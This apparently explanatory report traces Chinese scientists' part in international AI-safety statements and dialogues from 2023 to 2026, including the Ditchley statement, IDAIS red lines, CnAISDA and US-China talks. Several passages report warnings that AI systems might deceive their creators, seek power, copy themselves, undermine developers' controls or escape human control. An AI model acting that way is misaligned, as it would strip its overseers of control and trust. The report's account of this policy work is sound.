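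Longport's *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023) lists the speakers at Saturday's forum on AI safety and alignment. Altman gave his first speech to a Chinese audience, Russell held a dialogue with Andrew Yao, who was just entering the debate, and Hinton gave the closing speech. A Chinese financial news service streamed the forum on the social networks Weibo and WeChat. Russell worried most about the apparently unconstrained competition among technology companies, according to Wallstreetcn's *“Turing Award winner” Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023). Altman called for international cooperation and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, as an example. He also said that OpenAI would open-source more of its models to promote safety, according to Business Standard (2023).

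The academy released WuDao 3.0, a new family of models that anyone could download, at the same conference. This was in some tension with the morning's focus on keeping AI under control, because a developer cannot take back a model once other people have copies. But outsiders can test an open model more thoroughly, and these models were probably too weak to be very dangerous.

Zhang Hongjiang, the academy's chair, told Knight (2023), a reporter for *Wired*, that AI researchers in China were also deeply concerned about the new capabilities. He mentioned that the academy's own director had signed the pause letter. The academy had long concentrated on more immediate risks, he said, but would "definitely have more efforts working on AI alignment". He found the issue tricky because "smarter models can actually make things safer". If he was right, pausing work on smarter models could also delay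 progress on safety, which may be one reason a person could worry about AI and still not want a pause.

Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening. CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development* summarizes a speech he gave at a Beijing AI conference that summer, probably this one. The summary covers a "new industrial revolution" and its effects on work and business. Wu's attendance suggests that the ministry did not mind a programme with so much about risk, but he could just as well have come for the new models.

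### Zeng and the ambassador at the Security Council

On 18 July, Britain chaired the UN Security Council's first formal debate on AI. The verbatim record, the council's *9381st meeting* (2023), lists Zeng and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as the two outside experts. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, reminded the council that the creators of generative AI had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". He was presumably referring to the extinction statement.

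Zeng said he was giving his "personal view". He went further than he had in June, telling the council that both near-term and long-term AI carried "a risk of causing human extinction". The near-term risk, he said, arose because people had not yet found a way to stop AI from exploiting their weaknesses. In the long term, nobody had given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humankind, and finding one might take decades. He thought people might first have to change how they treated one another and other species.

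The reason given for the claim about near-term AI does not fully support it, since a missing safeguard does not prove a lethal threat. Other parts of the briefing offer more support. Zeng wanted to keep AI out of negotiations between countries, where it might amplify deception and distrust, and he wanted humans always to make the final decision on nuclear weapons. Together these remarks suggest how a machine that understands nothing could help cause a nuclear war. In these remarks, however, he called the danger of automated diplomacy "catastrophic" and did not mention extinction. He proposed a council working group on AI for peace and security but did not ask for a pause.

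Zhang Jun, China's ambassador, speaking for the government, said that the effects of AI might exceed the limits of human understanding, and that people must prevent it from running away "like a wild horse". He wanted countries to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" and that humankind could "press the pause button at critical moments". MIRI quotes the Chinese mission's English version, which has "stop button" instead. Zhang mentioned neither letter, and neither wording endorses the pause letter, because being able to interrupt a system is different from agreeing to halt training.

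Much of his speech was about other things. He listed privacy, false information, inequality and lost jobs as growing concerns, and singled out misuse by terrorists as a threat to peace. He wanted countries to be free to govern AI according to their own conditions, and said China would "continue to prioritize development". He also criticized developed countries for forming "exclusive small clubs" and obstructing other countries' technology, probably a reference to American restrictions on chips.

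The ambassador, Zhang Jun, thanked Zeng and Clark for their insights, but there is little reason to credit Zeng or the extinction statement for Zhang's remarks about control, since the science ministry's expert committee had already called for human control of AI in 2021. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister was more direct about existential risk than Zhang was. He said that if credible evidence of such a risk emerged, governments should negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor the use of AI.

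## From signatures to the International Dialogues on AI Safety

Andrew Yao did not sign the extinction statement in May 2023, but he later convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety with three of its signatories, Zhang Ya-Qin, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The dialogue took place from 18 to 20 October at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Some accounts wrongly place it at Bletchley Park, where the British government held its AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November. This is probably because the dialogue's organizers released the scientists' statement the day before the summit.

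Two of the conveners, Russell and Yao, had already discussed AI at the Beijing conference in June. The same week, Zhang, another convener, had hosted Max Tegmark, who also came to Ditchley, at Tsinghua. According to Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, more than 20 scientists and governance experts took part, but not all of them signed. The organizers' press release, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2023), lists 19 signatories. Four of them worked in mainland China: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang.

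### What they asked for

The signatories wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They published the statement in English and Chinese. In the Chinese text, which is slightly stronger, AI *will* (将) pose such a risk, and developers are to obtain regulators' approval rather than satisfy them that a system is safe. These differences may only be loose translation, but they count against the suspicion that Chinese scientists would sound alarmed only in front of foreigners.

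Unlike the extinction statement, this one recommended policies. Governments should require registration to create, sell or use any model above a certain capability threshold, including open-source copies. They should monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and have independent auditors check developers' information security and the safety of their models. (The Chinese version uses *anquan* for both "security" and "safety".) They should also define red lines and require the immediate shutdown of any system that crosses one, together with all its copies. Leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments should fund academic and nonprofit research on safety and governance in at least the same proportion.

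Developers of the most advanced models would have to show regulators, during training as well as before release, that their systems would not cross the red lines. In one respect this goes further than the pause letter, because the requirement has no end date, while a six-month pause could end with nothing solved. Russell said that developers who could not show their systems were safe "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." The Chinese conveners sounded milder in the same press release. Zhang wanted heavy investment in safety research, and Yao wanted the world to work together. But a few quotations selected for a press release are weak evidence of a disagreement, and all four conveners signed the same text.

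Some of the demands were hard to carry out. The statement did not name any red lines. Shutting down every copy is practically impossible for open models such as WuDao 3.0, which Zhang Hongjiang's own academy had released in June. The one-third rule did not define safety research. Teaching a chatbot to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could meet much of the requirement by relabelling work it was already doing.

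### The registration China already had

Registration had some precedent in China. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* points out that the country already required companies to register algorithms and undergo security reviews, but that these requirements did not focus on the safety of frontier AI.

China's 2023 rules exempt models that are not offered to the public, but the Ditchley proposal would require laboratories to register even those models if they were capable enough.

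On 11 October, a week before the meeting, a Chinese standards committee published a draft guide to security reviews for generative AI. It dealt with political content, discrimination, privacy and similar matters. Reviewers would ask a model 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of its answers would have to pass. A model could therefore pass the test with up to 10% of its answers failing, which may be tolerable in a chatbot but not in a system that might help someone build a biological weapon.

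A less noticed Chinese rule came closer to what the scientists wanted. That October, the science ministry and nine other departments finalized an ethics review system that required independent experts to review some AI projects before development began, including highly autonomous decision-making systems that pose risks to safety or health. Chinese officials had thus accepted in principle that the state may examine an AI system before anyone builds it, though Concordia AI found the rule's exact scope unclear and thought much would depend on enforcement.

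### A second text, and Bletchley

Four Chinese scholars also co-authored *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, an article by 24 authors that appeared that autumn: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi, a political scientist in Shanghai who sat on the same government expert committee as Xue. The article gives more of its reasoning than the Ditchley statement does. It warns that future autonomous systems might adopt harmful goals, deceive people and gain influence in society until nobody could take back control, and that this could end in "the marginalization or even extinction of humanity".

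"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" makes many of the same recommendations as the Ditchley statement. Both call for registration of frontier systems and for a third of research budgets to go to safety, though the paper lets that third cover ethics as well. Yao, Zhang and Bengio helped write the paper and convened the Ditchley meeting, so the two texts did not reach the same conclusions independently. The journal *Science* published a version of the paper in May 2024.

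China's government signed a milder statement, the Bletchley Declaration, along with 27 other countries and the European Union. It did so after Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister who had spoken at the Beijing conference in June, addressed the opening session at Bletchley Park on 1 November. The declaration mentions the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI. The signatories agreed to support research and keep talking, but they did not accept registration, audits or red lines.

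The scientists' statement of 31 October probably came too late to influence the government's decision to sign a day or two later. Xi Jinping had already announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October, the day the Ditchley meeting began. The initiative called for AI that "always remains under human control" and for testing based on levels of risk, and Wu cited it at Bletchley. The scientists may have helped to shape China's position in earlier years.

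### Who signed what

The last document in the table below is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of 22 October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely and controllably. A forum post, plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), reproduces the text.

| | Pause letter (March 2023) | Extinction statement (May 2023) | Ditchley statement (October 2023) | "Managing AI Risks" (2023) | Beijing and Venice dialogues (2024) | Superintelligence statement (October 2025) |
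|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Both | Yes |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both | Yes |
| Andrew Yao | – | – | Yes | Yes | Both | Yes |
| Xue Lan | – | – | – | Yes | Both | Yes |
| Zhang Hongjiang | – | – | Yes | – | Both | – |
| Fu Ying | – | – | – | – | Both | – |
| Gao Qiqi | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Brian Tse | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |

A dash means that there is no known signature. This is only weak evidence that someone did not sign the pause letter or the 2025 superintelligence statement, because each has tens of thousands of signatories. The Future of Life Institute names Yao among the supporters of the 2025 statement, and The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* adds Zhang Ya-Qin. Zeng said in 2026 that he and Xue had joined it too, according to the transcript in *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers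 to talk safety cooperation*, a post in the China newsletter Pekingnology.

The circle grew mostly by adding people closer to the state. Besides Xue, it now included Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who runs Tsinghua's centre for security studies. The demands also grew, from a six-month pause to an open-ended ban. Four prominent people in Chinese AI later backed the ban, though only one of them is known to have supported the pause. These positions are compatible, since the pause letter would have stopped systems just above GPT-4 and the ban concerns machines far beyond that. But their support for the ban suggests that their worries had not faded.

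In July 2024, Yao spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's main AI conference, where the audience included the officials and companies he needed to persuade. He said that people had found a way to create "a new species" many times more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" (quoted at length in Singer et al.). He thought the destruction might come from the nature of the machines or from malicious people. "There's absolutely no question about it," he added. That is a stronger claim than the extinction statement makes, and more certainty than anyone can justify about a technology that does not exist yet.

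### Beijing, Venice, Shanghai, London

The dialogues continued roughly once or twice a year. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists named their red lines: no AI system should copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. In Venice that September, they asked governments for agreements on how to respond to AI emergencies and for more research into how to verify safety claims. In Shanghai in July 2025, they cited evidence that some systems already undermine their developers' controls, and called for mandatory safety testing and red lines that an international body could help verify. In London in April 2026, they asked states to work together against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons.

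Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance, signed the Beijing meeting's statement. Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, Zhipu became the first Chinese developer to join an international set of voluntary safety commitments. The red lines may have influenced its decision, although Zhipu was a young company looking for customers abroad and had other reasons to join. The scientists also presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials. The organizers reported that the officials were enthusiastic, though this did not commit them to any action.

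The IDAIS London Declaration shifted the focus to AI-driven attacks and mentions loss of control only as one of the risks ahead. It predicts that groups or individuals with minimal resources will gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states "within the next year", meaning by April 2027. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed it, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Preventing AI-driven attacks from causing widespread harm to society") includes the full text.

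This was probably a sensible choice if the aim was to get governments to act. Washington and Beijing both fear terrorists and criminals, and they can act on that fear without admitting that their own companies' models might escape control. The scientists also hardened their demand for capability thresholds that would trigger testing and, if necessary, a delay in release. They wanted these thresholds in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

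### What changed in China

The best evidence that any of this affected Chinese institutions comes from Singer and colleagues, who conducted dozens of interviews and read hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. They trace the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit, partly to the 2023 statements. In their account, eminent Chinese scientists made AI safety a legitimate subject for policy, though still secondary to growth, by signing the extinction statement and attending the Bletchley summit. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at Bletchley, which gave the Chinese scientists a model. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically when Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese institute.

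The same people turn up at each stage. Yao, Xue, Zeng and Fu all helped build CnAISDA, which lists a Tsinghua address. Xue's institute hosted its launch with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean. A document handed out there called for scientific consensus on red lines and for action on systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", much like the statements from the dialogues.

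The signatories who founded CnAISDA already had influence before they signed anything, and they might have founded it even if nobody had written an open letter. The overlap between signatories and founders therefore doesn't show how much the signatures mattered apart from the signatories' positions. Interviews have a similar weakness, since people who worked for years on a cause tend to believe that their work mattered. Britain's decision to invite China to the Bletchley summit, which was controversial at the time, may have mattered as much as any statement.

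Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in international discussions. They do not claim that the scientists persuaded it. As of mid-2025 the association seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, while Britain's institute had more than 100 employees and about £50 million a year. CnAISDA did not test models or impose safety duties on Chinese developers, and its website was only in English. Its name and launch document differ for English and Chinese readers. The name puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. The English document calls for "early warning thresholds" for the most dangerous systems, while the Chinese version calls for early warning but does not mention thresholds.

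There were some domestic results. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed voluntary safety commitments published by an industry alliance under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues suggest that the people around CnAISDA may be influencing the leadership. That is possible, but three months earlier DeepSeek had released a model that surprised observers worldwide, which gave the leaders a separate reason to think about powerful AI made in China.

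In a July 2026 interview with the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, Xue called loss of control the most concerning kind of AI risk and said that humanity must keep ultimate control (translated by Pekingnology). He said that a growing number of people in the industry were asking whether to press the pause button. Asked whether a pause could work, he did not answer directly, but described AI that improves itself without human engineers as a stage "that must be avoided". The interview shows that the subject was no longer too marginal or sensitive for the newspaper, but he also praised Xi's foresight at some length, so it doesn't show that the party agrees with him about a pause.

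### Talks in Washington and New York

At the end of April 2026, Xue and Zeng spoke alongside Tegmark and David Krueger at a discussion of AI's existential risks that Senator Bernie Sanders had organized at the US Capitol. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that the four agreed uncontrollable AI was a plausible outcome and not distant science fiction.

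Zeng said that nobody yet knew how to keep a superintelligence safe, much as he had told the Security Council in 2023. He also argued that provably safe AI may be impossible, based on Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing's work on the limits of mathematical proof. That reads too much into their results, which rule out a method that works for every possible system but leave open whether engineers could prove a particular one safe. Xue called international efforts "fragmented" and blamed geopolitics, the speed of the technology and uncertainty about the risks. He suggested "safe zones" where American and Chinese researchers could work together on safety standards and technology.

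The event provoked some hostility. The *Washington Post* published an editorial calling Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard.

Less than five months later, Bessent led the American side in AI talks with China. The talks, planned for mid-September, took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, as part of trade negotiations with a team under Vice-Premier He Lifeng. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the subject in one sentence. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that during Xi's state visit to Washington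 that week, the governments agreed to set up an AI dialogue, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

Bessent's language had changed by then. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he described the next round, planned for Shenzhen, as a dialogue on "superintelligence" in which the two sides would share testing methods. The incident channel resembles proposals from Ditchley Park and Venice. But none of these reports credits the scientists, and two governments with powerful AI industries could easily have thought of it themselves.

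It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese news outlet Caixin that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. The scientists at Ditchley Park had proposed such requirements three years earlier.
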